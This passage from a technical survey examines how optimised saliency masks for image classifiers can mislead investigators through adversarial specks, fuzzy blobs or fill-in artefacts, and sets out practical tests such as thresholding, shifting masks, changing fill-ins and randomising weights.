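A search can also avoid committing to a single cut-off between kept and removed pixels. Singh and Namboodiri, in *Saliency as a Schedule*, a 2024 conference paper, optimise one unbounded value $q(u)$ per pixel, after smoothing, and derive 20 masks from it:

$$m_k(u)=\sigma\bigl(q(u)-t_k\bigr).$$

The program sets the thresholds $t_k$ so that the masks grow in equal steps from almost nothing to the whole image, and recalculates them as the search proceeds. The search maximises the sum of the class logits over all 20 composites, minimises the same sum with the kept and removed regions swapped, or does both at once. It has no area penalty, since masks of every size contribute to the sum.

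This arrangement makes it harder for a pixel to get stuck. A pixel with the value 3 has a mask value of 0.993 and a sigmoid factor of only 0.007 at a threshold of −2, but a mask value of 0.5 and a factor of 0.25 at a threshold of 3. A pixel that is saturated in most of the masks can therefore still respond through one or two others. Some pixels could still get stuck if the pixel values form groups so far apart that some lie far from every threshold.

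Singh and Namboodiri contrast their masks with those of I-GOS and iGOS++, which are scaled down, weakening every region at once and giving globally blurred composites. They move a threshold instead, which leaves most pixels almost fully kept or removed. This fixes the order in which regions are added, so every larger mask contains all the smaller ones. The method therefore assumes that a region that matters alone still matters when the classifier receives more of the image. That assumption would mislead for Kelly and Chockler's ladybug, which was classified as a newt when they added a few more of its own pixels.

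The evidence for the method is limited. Singh and Namboodiri report numerical tests only on handwritten digits and the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 with a VGG16 network, the difference between the method's insertion and deletion scores was 0.53, compared with 0.39 for the best of four older methods. None of those four optimises a mask, so the comparison can't show whether the schedule prevents mask values from getting stuck. Singh and Namboodiri also compare the method with iGOS++ and extremal perturbations, which do optimise masks, but only by showing selected examples on full-size ImageNet photographs.

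## What fragmented and fuzzy masks lead investigators to believe

An investigator usually gets only the finished mask, without the history of the search, and has to judge from its appearance whether to believe it. Scattered specks suggest noise or a badly trained classifier, while a soft blob over the animal suggests a sensible one. Both impressions can be wrong, which gives four cases:

| Mask | What is true | Mistaken conclusion |
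|---|---|---|
| Fragmented, an artefact | The search produced the specks | The classifier relies on scattered specks |
| Fragmented, true | The classifier relies on small scattered cues | The specks are noise, and a smoother mask would be better |
| Fuzzy, roughly right | The evidence lies somewhere under the blob | Everything under the blob is evidence |
| Fuzzy, wrong | The evidence is elsewhere, or is a small detail that the blob hides | The classifier recognises the object that the blob covers |

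### Specks that the search made

Fong and Vedaldi's optimised mask for an image of a maypole has sharp marks in the sky above the pole, which are adversarial artefacts. An investigator who trusted them would conclude that GoogLeNet recognises maypoles by details of the sky. The investigator might then reject a sound classifier, or collect new photographs to correct a dependence it doesn't have.

Such specks can also arise without gradients or intermediate mask values. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) removed pixels outright, one at a time, and recorded which ones lasted longest. For one network, ResNet20, the surviving pixels clustered along the bottom border of the images. Carter and colleagues traced this pattern to the way their program broke ties between pixels. Without that explanation, an investigator could naturally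 have concluded that the network relied on the ground beneath the objects.

### How few pixels are enough

The same experiments are the best-known argument against dismissing specks. Carter and colleagues tested whether a classifier can be confident about an image when it receives only pixels that mean nothing to a person. They call such confidence overinterpretation. Their networks are convolutional designs from the mid-2010s, and most of the tests use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes.

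Their sufficient input subset is a set of pixels $S$ that is sufficient in Kelly and Chockler's sense and also reaches a chosen confidence:

$$f_c(x_S)\ge\tau,$$

where $x_S$ keeps the pixels in $S$ and replaces all others with the average value over the dataset. The threshold $\tau$ is 0.99 for CIFAR-10. To find a subset, the program masks each of the 1,024 pixels in turn and measures the network's confidence each time. It permanently removes the pixel whose loss did the least damage, then repeats the test on the remaining 1,023, and so on until nothing is left. Finally it restores pixels to the blank image in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, and stops when the confidence reaches 0.99.

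This takes about half a million evaluations for one CIFAR-10 image. A 299 × 299 pixel photograph would need about four billion, so the ImageNet experiments used a shortcut, which computes the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask and removes 100 pixels at a time. The resulting subsets still reach the threshold, but they may be larger than necessary.

On CIFAR-10, the average sufficient subset contained less than 5% of the image, or about 50 pixels. When Carter and colleagues kept exactly 5% of every test image, the networks classified these remnants about as accurately as the full images and were slightly more confident, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average. Four people who tried to classify 100 such remnants got 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people shown whole images. A network trained to resist adversarial perturbations also had tiny subsets that looked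 meaningless.

On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the pixels on average to reach a confidence of 0.9. Many of these pixels lay near the image borders. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they lay in the sky.

These subsets do produce the label, but only against a flat background that never appeared in the network's training data. They mostly didn't work on other networks. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. ResNet20 and VGG16 scored 29.2% and 27.5%. Carter and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10 contains many patterns that a network might learn to rely on. But a search for the 51 pixels out of 1,024 that work best on one network would also tend to find quirks of that network.

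### Training on the specks alone

To show that the subsets contain real signals, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on images reduced to their selected 5% of pixels, with the other pixels set to the average. They tested these networks on test images reduced in the same way. As a control, they repeated the training with 5% of the pixels chosen at random.

| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
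|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Full | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Full | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

On ImageNet, Inception v3 trained on 10% of each image's pixels reached 71.4% accuracy on similarly reduced images. The standard version, trained and tested on full images, reaches about 77.5%.

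A network trained only on specks has nothing else to use, so a fragmented mask would be the correct explanation for that network. An investigator who smoothed the mask into a blob would be including evidence that the network never received. The networks trained on random pixels are the clearest example, because they still classified about half the images correctly even though the choice of pixels can't have revealed the class.

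The near-perfect scores for selected pixels are harder to interpret. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that a mask's shape can leak the class. If every removed pixel gets the same value and no kept pixel has that value, a retrained network can work out which positions the mask kept, and may learn to recognise the class from those positions rather than from the image content. Carter and colleagues nearly meet this condition because they fill removed pixels with the average colour, which a kept pixel will seldom match exactly.

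*Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) demonstrates such a leak. The experimenters added four solid rectangles to images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, then trained a mask generator and a classifier together. The masks often kept some of the rectangles and avoided the digit, so that the choice of rectangles encoded the label. The classifier reached about 99% accuracy, but this fell to about 33% for some digits when the experimenters added randomly placed openings to the masks. When they included such openings from the start of training, the masks concentrated on the digits, and average accuracy with the openings stayed above 93% for every digit.

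As a precaution, Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the class that the original network predicted, not for the true class. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation method given the true label can make that label more predictable from the selected pixels than from the entire image. A method that works from the image alone can't do this, because processing an image never adds information about its label.

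The precaution doesn't prevent the pixels from encoding the original network's answer, and the cross-tests between architectures suggest that they do. ResNet20 reached 94.9% when trained on subsets selected with ResNet18, up from 92.5% on full images. ResNet18 fell from 95.2% to 92.5% when trained on ResNet20's subsets. In both cases the accuracy roughly matched that of the network that had selected the pixels. Carter and colleagues take the successful transfer as evidence that the subsets contain signals valid for any architecture. It could equally mean that the new networks learned to recover the old network's answer from the colours or positions of the kept pixels.

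*Hide&Seek* (2026) proposes a fill-in that would remove the clue. It replaces the removed pixels with values drawn from the conditional distribution $p(\mathbf{X}_{\bar S}\mid\mathbf{x}_S)$, which could plausibly occur next to the kept pixels, instead of a fixed colour. The composite images then have the same distribution as real images, so a network can't tell which pixels are replacements. This derivation treats the set of kept pixels as fixed, but a mask search chooses the set after processing the whole photograph, so the choice may still carry some information.

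The retrained networks also can't substitute for the originals. When Carter and colleagues tested them on full images, the networks scored only 21% to 42%, and the paper acknowledges that they may use different features from a network trained on full images. The experiments therefore show that specks can be enough for high accuracy, but not whether the specks in a particular mask explain a particular classification.

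There are still practical reasons to take the specks seriously. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them and should have needed more pixels to reach the threshold. When Carter and colleagues trained ResNet20 with a random fifth of the pixels missing from each image, its sufficient subsets grew, and its accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose from 69.4% to 75.5%. An investigator who had dismissed the specks as noise might not have tried this.

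### Adversarial patterns that predict the class

The adversarial origin of a pattern is often taken as proof that it is meaningless. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue against this. They call any function $f$ that turns an image into a number a feature. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and features scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

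$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[y\,f(x)\bigr]\ge\rho>0.$$

It is robust if some of this correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr]\ge\gamma>0.$$

Suppose a feature averages +0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats, so its correlation with the label is 0.5. If an invisible change to the pixels can shift it by 0.8 in either direction, the correlation under attack is −0.3. Training for accuracy alone does not discourage a network from using this feature, which helps it classify ordinary photographs but misleads it on manipulated ones.

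To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered and relabelled every image in a training set. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog with a small adversarial perturbation so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". People still see the original objects in these images, so nearly all the labels look wrong to them. Yet a new network trained on this set correctly classified 63.3% of the *unaltered* CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%.

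In this version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose each wrong label at random, and a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that the perturbation had changed slightly. A stricter version gives every image in a class the same wrong label, so every dog is labelled "cat". A network that learned the visible shapes would then label real dogs as cats. The accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class.

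This makes it unsafe to reject a mask merely because it resembles an adversarial perturbation, but it is only weak evidence for trusting the mask. The accuracies measure what a network can learn from a whole training set of perturbations, and some individual perturbations may contain no predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite perturbations constructed by Nakkiran from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to a particular set of network weights.

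In the experiment, the perturbation adds cat features to a picture of a dog. A mask search can likewise give the composite image a pattern that the original photograph lacked. Even if that pattern predicts the class in general, it had no part in the original classification.

Researchers also disagree about how seriously to take these features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) expects truly useful features to be enough on their own for a network to learn good general representations and, as its title indicates, disputes that these features meet that standard. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates two kinds of predictive but fragile features. Some respond to small patterns that occur together with recognisable ones, while others respond to accidents of the dataset unrelated to the object. An auditor would worry much more about a classifier that relied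 on the accidents, but specks in a mask could come from either kind of feature.

### Why fuzzy masks reassure

Investigators who prefer tidy masks may misread a model. Ilyas and colleagues write that imposing priors on explanations hides features that are predictive for standard networks. Carter and colleagues warn that explanation methods biased towards human expectations may lead users to think that a model behaves as intended. Removing the smoothness prior from the mask search doesn't solve this, because the search could then return an adversarial mask.

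In practice, a fuzzy mask is easier to accept because it usually covers the object that people would point to. Somani and Prasad (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, explain why covering the object is the wrong standard. They study the use of saliency maps to outline objects, a task that requires a map to cover each object completely. But a classifier may need only an aeroplane's wings, in which case a faithful map would leave out the fuselage. They also report that a classifier can use background foliage or a perch to tell bird species apart. In both cases, a map that covered the whole object would look better but be less accurate.

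When a fuzzy mask is roughly right, its error is that it covers too large an area. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog by its muzzle and the mask covers the dog's head and shoulders. The investigator can safely say that some of the evidence lies in that area, but not that the shoulders contributed to the label. The mask is good enough for checking that the classifier used the dog rather than a sofa in the background, but not for predicting what will happen when the muzzle is hidden.

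### A 12-pixel tag under a 36-pixel mask

A small cue on top of a large object is more dangerous. Suppose a farm puts yellow ear tags on calves under treatment, and a classifier has learned to label photographs "diseased calf" from the tag alone. The photograph measures 224 × 224 pixels and the tag measures 12 × 12. The ideal mask would keep the tag's 144 pixels and remove the rest.

Smoothing by a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels turns a kept square of side $L$ into a soft hill. Its height at the centre is

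$$p(L)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{L}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)^{2},$$

where erf is the error function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies within a certain distance of its middle. With $\sigma=8$ and $L=12$, this is 0.547² ≈ 0.30. Many programs display only mask values above 0.5, and the tag then vanishes from the map. An investigator would conclude that the classifier has no local cue. If the program instead rescales the map so that its highest value is 1 and then applies the same threshold, a blob of about 330 pixels appears, more than twice the size of the tag.

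When smoothing is part of the search, the classifier receives the smoothed mask. A mask that opened only the tag would show it at about a quarter of its normal contrast, and the classifier would probably no longer predict the class. To reach a value of 0.95 at the centre, the search has to open a square about 36 pixels wide ($p(36)\approx0.95$). That square covers 1,296 pixels, nine times the area of the tag, and the other 1,152 pixels show the calf's ear, its eye and part of its cheek. Even with a threshold of 0.5, the visible part of the mask is more than seven times as large as the tag.

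The mask misleads the investigator because it is in the right place. It is centred on the calf's head, so the investigator concludes that the classifier examines the animal's face for signs of illness. Only someone who had planted the tag would know that the classifier is using the tag instead.

The width of the mask also depends on how much contrast the classifier needs. If half the tag's contrast is enough to keep the label, the mask only needs to be a square 17 pixels wide, about twice the tag's area. So the same cue can produce a small blob with one classifier and a large one with another, although both rely on the same 144 pixels.

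### Do people trust the right maps?

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured how much people trust saliency maps that look different. They asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate maps for ten images from each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. The maps showed the plain gradient of the class score for three networks per dataset, so they weren't optimised masks.

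One network had ordinary training. Another had adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the same answer when an attacker changes the pixels slightly. The third had adversarial training plus a Gaussian filter after an early layer, which smoothed the network's internal activations, not the finished map. Participants didn't know which network a map belonged to. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether it led them to trust the classification.

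| Network | Sufficiency | Trust | Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial training and smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

When participants compared the maps directly, 58% found those from the smoothed network easiest to understand, 27% chose those from adversarial training alone, and 15% chose those from ordinary training.

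People least trusted the maps from the most accurate of the three networks, whose accuracy was about ten points higher. The extra trust in the adversarially trained networks might be partly deserved, because they held up far better under attack. On CIFAR-10, they correctly classified about 54% of attacked images, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary network. But the participants had no information about attacks and could only go by the maps. Their comments suggest they were comparing the maps with the objects. They called the ordinary maps "too noisy" and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object better.

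The maps weren't much more faithful to their networks either. Bhusal and colleagues also removed the highest-rated pixels from test images and measured how far the classifier's output fell. Smoothing the network raised this score only from 0.22 to 0.23 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10, while trust rose by more than one point on the five-point scale.

Each map described a different network, so the study can't show how people would react to a sharp and a smooth mask for the *same* classification. Bhusal and colleagues also don't report whether participants trusted correct classifications more than wrong ones, which would be more useful for an auditor to know. The sufficiency ratings contrast oddly with Carter and colleagues' results, in which people struggled to classify images from pixels that were demonstrably sufficient for the network.

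### Highlighting what the network cannot use

Nobody can prove that a convincing highlighted region in an ordinary photograph is wrong, so Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025) built a network for which they could prove it in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They used it to test Grad-CAM, a popular method that doesn't search for a mask, and several related methods.

Grad-CAM works on the activation maps of a late convolutional layer, small grids that record where in the image each filter responded. For each grid, it averages the gradient of the class score over all positions to get a single weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Each weight applies to an entire grid, even if the later layers use only part of it. Suppose a filter responds with strength 1 at both the top and the bottom of an image,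 but the gradient is 0.4 in the top half of its grid and 0 in the bottom half. The average is 0.2, so Grad-CAM assigns 0.2 to both places.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG16 so that its final layers received nothing from the lower part of these grids, by holding the corresponding weights at zero throughout training. As a result, the lowest 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, couldn't affect the output. The network still ranked the correct ImageNet label first for 66.5% of images, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the block. They then made test images with one object in the usable part and another of the same class in the unusable part.

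The measure divides the saliency map's strength in the unusable zone by its strength over the whole image, where strength is the square root of the sum of squared values. A correct map would score 0, and one with the same value everywhere would score about 49 out of 100. On images assembled from ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM averaged 22.7. It favoured the usable zone but often also marked the second object, which had contributed nothing. Such a map would suggest to a viewer that the network had found both objects.

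Of the eight related methods tested, only HiResCAM scored 0. Opti-CAM, which finds its map by optimisation, scored 32.7, worse than Grad-CAM. A pixel mask would have an advantage because changing pixels in the unusable zone can't change the class score. In a preservation search, the area penalty would therefore remove those pixels from the mask, unless a smoothness prior spread the mask into the zone. Opti-CAM lacks this advantage because it too combines whole activation grids, so it can't keep the top of a grid while discarding the bottom.

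The result also weakens a common reason for trusting a map, that other methods produce a similar one. Somani and Prasad found that explanation methods often disagree, with Grad-CAM's and LIME's regions for the same image often overlapping by less than 40% of their combined area. They suggest treating agreement as a sign of stability, but not as ground truth. In the network with the unusable zone, seven of the eight methods agreed in highlighting pixels that had no influence on the answer.

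## How to test whether a mask shows real evidence

An investigator can test a mask by changing the mask, the search or the classifier and checking whether the result changes as it should if the evidence is real. This is more informative than judging the mask's appearance or its agreement with other maps, neither of which shows that the mask is right. It makes sense to start with the fastest tests, which are thresholding a finished mask, moving it and replacing its fill-in. Each takes only a few runs of the classifier. The later tests repeat the search, which is slower but still practical. Trędowicz and colleagues report that a 2,000-step search takes about 40 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

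At the start, it is worth recording the class probability on the original photograph, on the composite image and on the fill-in alone. If a preservation composite gets 0.95 and the blurred fill-in alone gets 0.90, the region preserved by the mask adds only 0.05. A control mask also helps. The simplest is the same mask moved to another part of the photograph, so that its area and edges stay the same but it covers different content.

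### 1. Threshold the mask and query the classifier again

One way to test a mask is to set every value above a threshold to 1 and every other value to 0, build the composite image and run the classifier on it. The test covers several thresholds, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

Thresholding the mask and running the classifier again detects masks that rely on faint changes or half-blended pixels. The adversarial mask in the linear example had no values below 0.98, so the thresholded mask removes nothing and the class probability returns to its original value. For a fuzzy preservation mask, raising the threshold shows how much of the blob the classifier needs.

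Thresholding leaves an already binary mask unchanged, so the mask passes the test even if it saturated prematurely or its sharp outline suggests an object to the classifier. A correct mask can fail, because thresholding creates a hard edge that may change the label. Softening the edge over two or three pixels and querying the classifier again helps to tell these cases apart.

Sometimes the label disappears at one threshold and returns at another. An auditor then has no good reason to pick one threshold and present the region it leaves as the evidence. Sagemüller and Verdier note that an ablation path may also cross the decision boundary several times or not at all. For critical applications, they suggest discarding paths that never cross it and using a different method.

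### 2. Shift the mask a few pixels

Shifting the mask by two to five pixels in each direction while the photograph stays in place detects patterns fitted to exact pixels. A one-pixel shift is enough to cancel the speckle in the linear example. A solid square 36 pixels wide still covers 92% of its original area after a three-pixel shift, so its effect should barely change.

The test has to move the mask relative to the photograph. Trędowicz and colleagues rotate, crop, flip and blur the composite image during their search, but the mask and the photograph move together. A convolutional network responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears, so a false pattern could still affect the network after the whole composite is shifted. Fong and Vedaldi's jitter moves the photograph relative to the mask. If the search used jitter, it has already selected masks that still work after small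 shifts, so the test should use larger shifts.

The shift test doesn't catch coarse artefacts, and it can also reject a mask that follows a thin cue. If a mask follows a blood vessel three pixels wide, shifting it three pixels sideways moves it completely off the vessel. Widening the mask by three pixels on each side before shifting it prevents this, because the widened mask still covers the vessel.

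### 3. Change the fill-in

One test is to keep the mask but fill the removed pixels with grey, noise or an inpainted background instead of blur. This detects masks that depend on the fill used during the search.

On ten photographs, Trędowicz and colleagues found that their preservation masks had an average class probability of 0.93 with a blurred fill-in and 0.68 with a grey one. The fill-in made no difference for a carousel (0.97 with both), but for a coucal, a type of bird, the probability fell from 1.00 with the blurred fill-in to 0.26 with the grey one. They regard the drop as a measure of how much the mask relies on the coarse context in the blurred copy, not as a defect of the search. That is fair, but an auditor given only the coucal mask could easily conclude that those pixels are enough for the label.

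The grey fill-in might also have lowered the probability by itself, since classifiers can respond to the outline or colour of a grey area. One failure therefore doesn't prove that a mask is wrong, and testing with several fill-ins is better than testing with two. Repeating the search with a new fill-in is also useful. When Sagemüller and Verdier did this with blurs of different widths, the ablation paths in their two examples differed noticeably, though not fundamentally.

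#### When the fill-in restores what the mask removed

An inpainting network fills a hole with plausible content based on what surrounds it. This avoids flat patches, but the network may put back the object the investigator wanted to remove. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) describe such a case in *Inpainting Insights*, which adapts LIME, a method that switches segments of an image on and off. In a photograph of rose hips, the segments missed a few of the fruit's pixels along the border. The inpainting network, LaMa, rebuilt the fruit from those pixels, and the classifier's confidence stayed high.

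An investigator who saw only the confidence might have concluded that the rose hips didn't matter. When Lindl and colleagues widened the removed area by 8 pixels, LaMa filled it with background instead, and the confidence dropped sharply. Optimised masks could also leave traces of the object, especially if smoothing has blurred their edges. The investigator should threshold the mask and widen the removed area before inpainting, then look at the filled image.

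Widening the hole may remove other evidence along with the object. An 8-pixel border turns a 40 × 40 pixel hole into one of 56 × 56 pixels, which nearly doubles its area. In a test on 100 photographs, Lindl and colleagues got their best results with a 3-pixel border, although the differences were small. A useful control is to remove only the border and leave the object in place. If the confidence drops as much as before, the surroundings may explain the drop.

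If someone has designed a classifier to recognise edited images and treat them differently, no fill-in helps. Sagemüller and Verdier warn that, as far as they know, every black-box saliency method can be deceived this way.

### 4. Repeat the search with other starting points, sizes and smoothness

One test is to repeat the search five to ten times from different initial masks, then with several target areas and smoothing strengths. Counting how often each pixel appears in the resulting masks gives a map of the regions the runs share. Regions that appear in only one run may come from premature saturation, a poor local optimum or randomness in the search.

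In an early example, *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models*, Kang, Jung and Lee (2019) looked for regions whose removal would make a chosen class more probable, using the same kind of area and smoothness penalties as Fong and Vedaldi. Each run on the same photograph produced a different mask. They suspect that the cause is the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, because a search can raise the probability of one class either by raising its logit or by lowering the others. They report that the masks became consistent when they added a penalty on one of these two routes. They support both findings only with selected images and don't test the explanation separately.

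Trędowicz and colleagues ran their search five times per photograph and measured how well the masks agreed by dividing the area that two masks shared by the total area they covered. The result was about 0.6 for both networks when the search preserved the class probability. Two masks of equal size with this overlap share about three quarters of their pixels. But every mask in the published algorithm starts from the same values, so the runs probably differed only in the random fill-ins and image changes. If so, the result measures how sensitive the search is to that randomness, and different starting masks could still lead to other solutions.

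Agreement between runs doesn't show that a mask is right. Lindl and colleagues explained each of 100 photographs ten times and measured how well the rankings of the top ten segments agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary LIME, which fills each segment with its average colour, scored 0.89, and their inpainting version scored 0.85. Yet in a photograph of a plaster, the inpainting version identified the plaster as the most important segment, while ordinary LIME and seven other rules for choosing a fill colour did not. A strong smoothness prior can also make runs agree.

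Disagreement between runs can also be harmless. Trędowicz and colleagues found that in photographs with several objects of the same kind, such as a basket of strawberries, their masks kept only one or a few. If one run keeps the strawberry on the left and another keeps the one on the right, both may be correct. The investigator can test this by showing the classifier each strawberry separately and then removing both from the photograph.

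#### Path scores at different filter widths

An investigator who varies the smoothness has to decide how much is enough. If the objects are annotated, the investigator could choose the setting with the best pointing-game result, but annotations are rarely available. Sagemüller and Verdier propose using the scores of the ablation paths instead.

They optimised boundary-straddling pairs of paths for ResNet50 on 100 COCO images, using Gaussian filters of different widths, and plotted a histogram of the scores for each width. With little smoothing, a separate group of pairs, which they identify as adversarial, scored above 0.5. This group had disappeared by a filter width of 5 pixels, and the pointing-game score peaked at 7 pixels.

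A very high score is suspicious, even though the search tries to maximise it, because real evidence limits how high the score can go. Suppose a classifier needs the whole of a dog's head, which covers 10% of the photograph. A retaining path can then keep the label until about 90% of the image is gone. If the label survives until 99.5% is gone, the path must be preserving something else, which could be a much smaller cue or an adversarial fold in the decision boundary. The limit is even tighter for a boundary-straddling pair, because one path must keep the label and the other must lose it while the two stay similar. A very high score for a pair means that small differences between the masks have large effects on the classifier, as in an adversarial perturbation.

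A separate group of high-scoring masks is more informative than a high average score. Smoothing constrains every mask, so all scores should fall somewhat. If the high-scoring group disappears while the other scores change little, its scores probably depended on details finer than the smoothing filter. Those details could still be real evidence, since a classifier that relied on small ear tags might produce the same high-scoring group, which smoothing would also remove.

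The histogram also describes a collection of images, so an auditor with one doubtful mask would need to run the search on perhaps a hundred similar photographs to see whether that mask's score belongs to the high group. The value 0.5 is not a general limit. Two identical paths would score 1 by the published formula, so the histograms evidently use a shifted or rescaled version. An auditor can copy the method of increasing the smoothing until a separate high-scoring group disappears. Sagemüller and Verdier expect this to work in other applications, where the right filter width may be very different, because the score doesn't depend on the scale of the image.

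They also report an exception for paths optimised for the contrastive score. Pointing-game accuracy for these paths fell steadily as they widened the filter, because smoothing pushed the masks' peaks towards the image border. The rule held again once they suppressed the borders.

### 5. Compare preservation with deletion

A preservation mask can be tested by deleting the region it keeps and classifying the rest of the original photograph. A deletion mask can be tested by showing the classifier only the region it removes. If a region produces the label and removing it destroys the label, we have more reason to think that the region mattered in the original. If a preservation region produces the label but removing it changes nothing, the photograph may contain other equally good evidence, or the composite may have misled the classifier.

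One would expect the features that a retaining ablation path keeps longest to be the ones that a dissipating path removes first. Sagemüller and Verdier often found otherwise, but the seals and strawberries show why a mismatch doesn't always mean that a mask is faulty. Test results also depend on the objective a mask was optimised for. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the top-ranked 10% of pixels for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, their preservation masks gave an average class probability of 74%, compared with 43% for iGOS++. When they removed pixels in order of rank, the average probability over the whole removal was 40% for their masks and 27% for iGOS++, where lower is better. This is unsurprising, because iGOS++ also optimises for deletion.

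A mask can pass both tests, keeping its pixels and removing them, and still mislead. In the linear example, keeping only the pixels with positive contributions gives a very large logit, and removing them gives an equally extreme negative one. Yet these pixels are scattered across the photograph and don't correspond to any object or region. A three-pixel shift would reveal that the mask depends on exact alignment.

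### 6. Randomise the classifier's weights

One test is to replace the weights in a copy of the classifier with random numbers, repeat the search with the same settings and compare the two masks. If they look alike, the mask reflects the photograph's edges, the smoothness prior or the fill-in more than anything the classifier learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this kind of check in 2018. According to *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022), only a few of the methods Adebayo's team examined passed, including the plain gradient and Grad-CAM.

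Trędowicz and colleagues applied the check to their own search, using 100 ImageNet photographs, because their masks can look like the output of an edge detector. Masks from the trained and randomised networks had an overlap of only 0.04 and a correlation of 0.28, which is good evidence that the search doesn't simply trace edges.

Passing the weight-randomisation check is not evidence that a mask is free of adversarial patterns. An adversarial pattern depends on the fine detail of the weights, so randomising them will change it completely, and the mask will pass. The check can also be too easy because a randomised network may give nearly the same output for every image. Almost any mask then preserves that output, and the area penalty determines the result. The mask for the randomised network will then differ from the original whether or not the original was right.

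A less drastic version of the test keeps the weights and changes the label. Trędowicz and colleagues used a photograph of a sundae that a vision transformer labels "ice cream" with a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" with 0.44. The mask for ice cream covered the white scoop, and the mask for chocolate sauce covered the brown drizzle. Each used less than 2% of the image. In this one photograph, at least, the search was not just finding the most conspicuous part.

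### Showing the mask to another classifier

If a mask exploits a weakness in one network, it may not work on another. In July 2026, Trędowicz and colleagues reported a test of this on two very different networks, ViT-S/16 (a small vision transformer) and ConvNeXt-Tiny (a convolutional network). They used 100 photographs that both networks classified correctly. They made masks on each network with their search, SEAMS, then kept the top-ranked 10% of pixels and estimated the others from their neighbours. The table gives the average class probability in per cent.

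| Network used for the mask | Pixels kept | Tested on the same network | Tested on the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | SEAMS | 58.8 | 53.6 |
| ViT-S/16 | Integrated gradients | 28.3 | 28.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | SEAMS | 67.7 | 60.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Integrated gradients | 47.1 | 40.8 |

Random pixels scored 51.6 on ViT-S/16 and 43.9 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, higher than integrated gradients in three of the four tests. They score well because a random tenth of the pixels is spread evenly over the photograph, so the rest are easy to estimate. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore describe the random map as the best case for this way of filling in pixels. A solid box in the centre, the worst case, scored 13.5 and 17.4.

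The masks made on ViT-S/16 beat random pixels by 7 points on that network and by 10 points on ConvNeXt-Tiny, so their advantage transferred. The masks made on ConvNeXt-Tiny beat random pixels by 24 points on that network but by only 9 on ViT-S/16, so almost two thirds of their advantage was specific to the network they were made on.

Some of the SEAMS score may also come from the filling-in, because most of the top-ranked 10% of pixels have mask values almost tied at zero. If these pixels are scattered, they help reconstruct the photograph just as random pixels do. A solid box combined with randomly chosen pixels would be a fairer control.

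A mask that transfers to a differently built network is easier to trust, because a pattern fitted to one network's weights would work on the other only by luck. Masks that the search made separately for the two networks had an overlap of only 0.13, so the masks didn't transfer merely because both searches had chosen the same regions.

A mask can transfer to a second network for reasons other than luck. Adversarial perturbations can transfer between networks, and networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same fragile patterns. The mask may also show something that any competent classifier would recognise. If it shows a bear's face, a second network will probably classify it as a bear, even if the first one relied on the snow. Transfer shows that the region contains evidence for the class, not that the original classifier used it.

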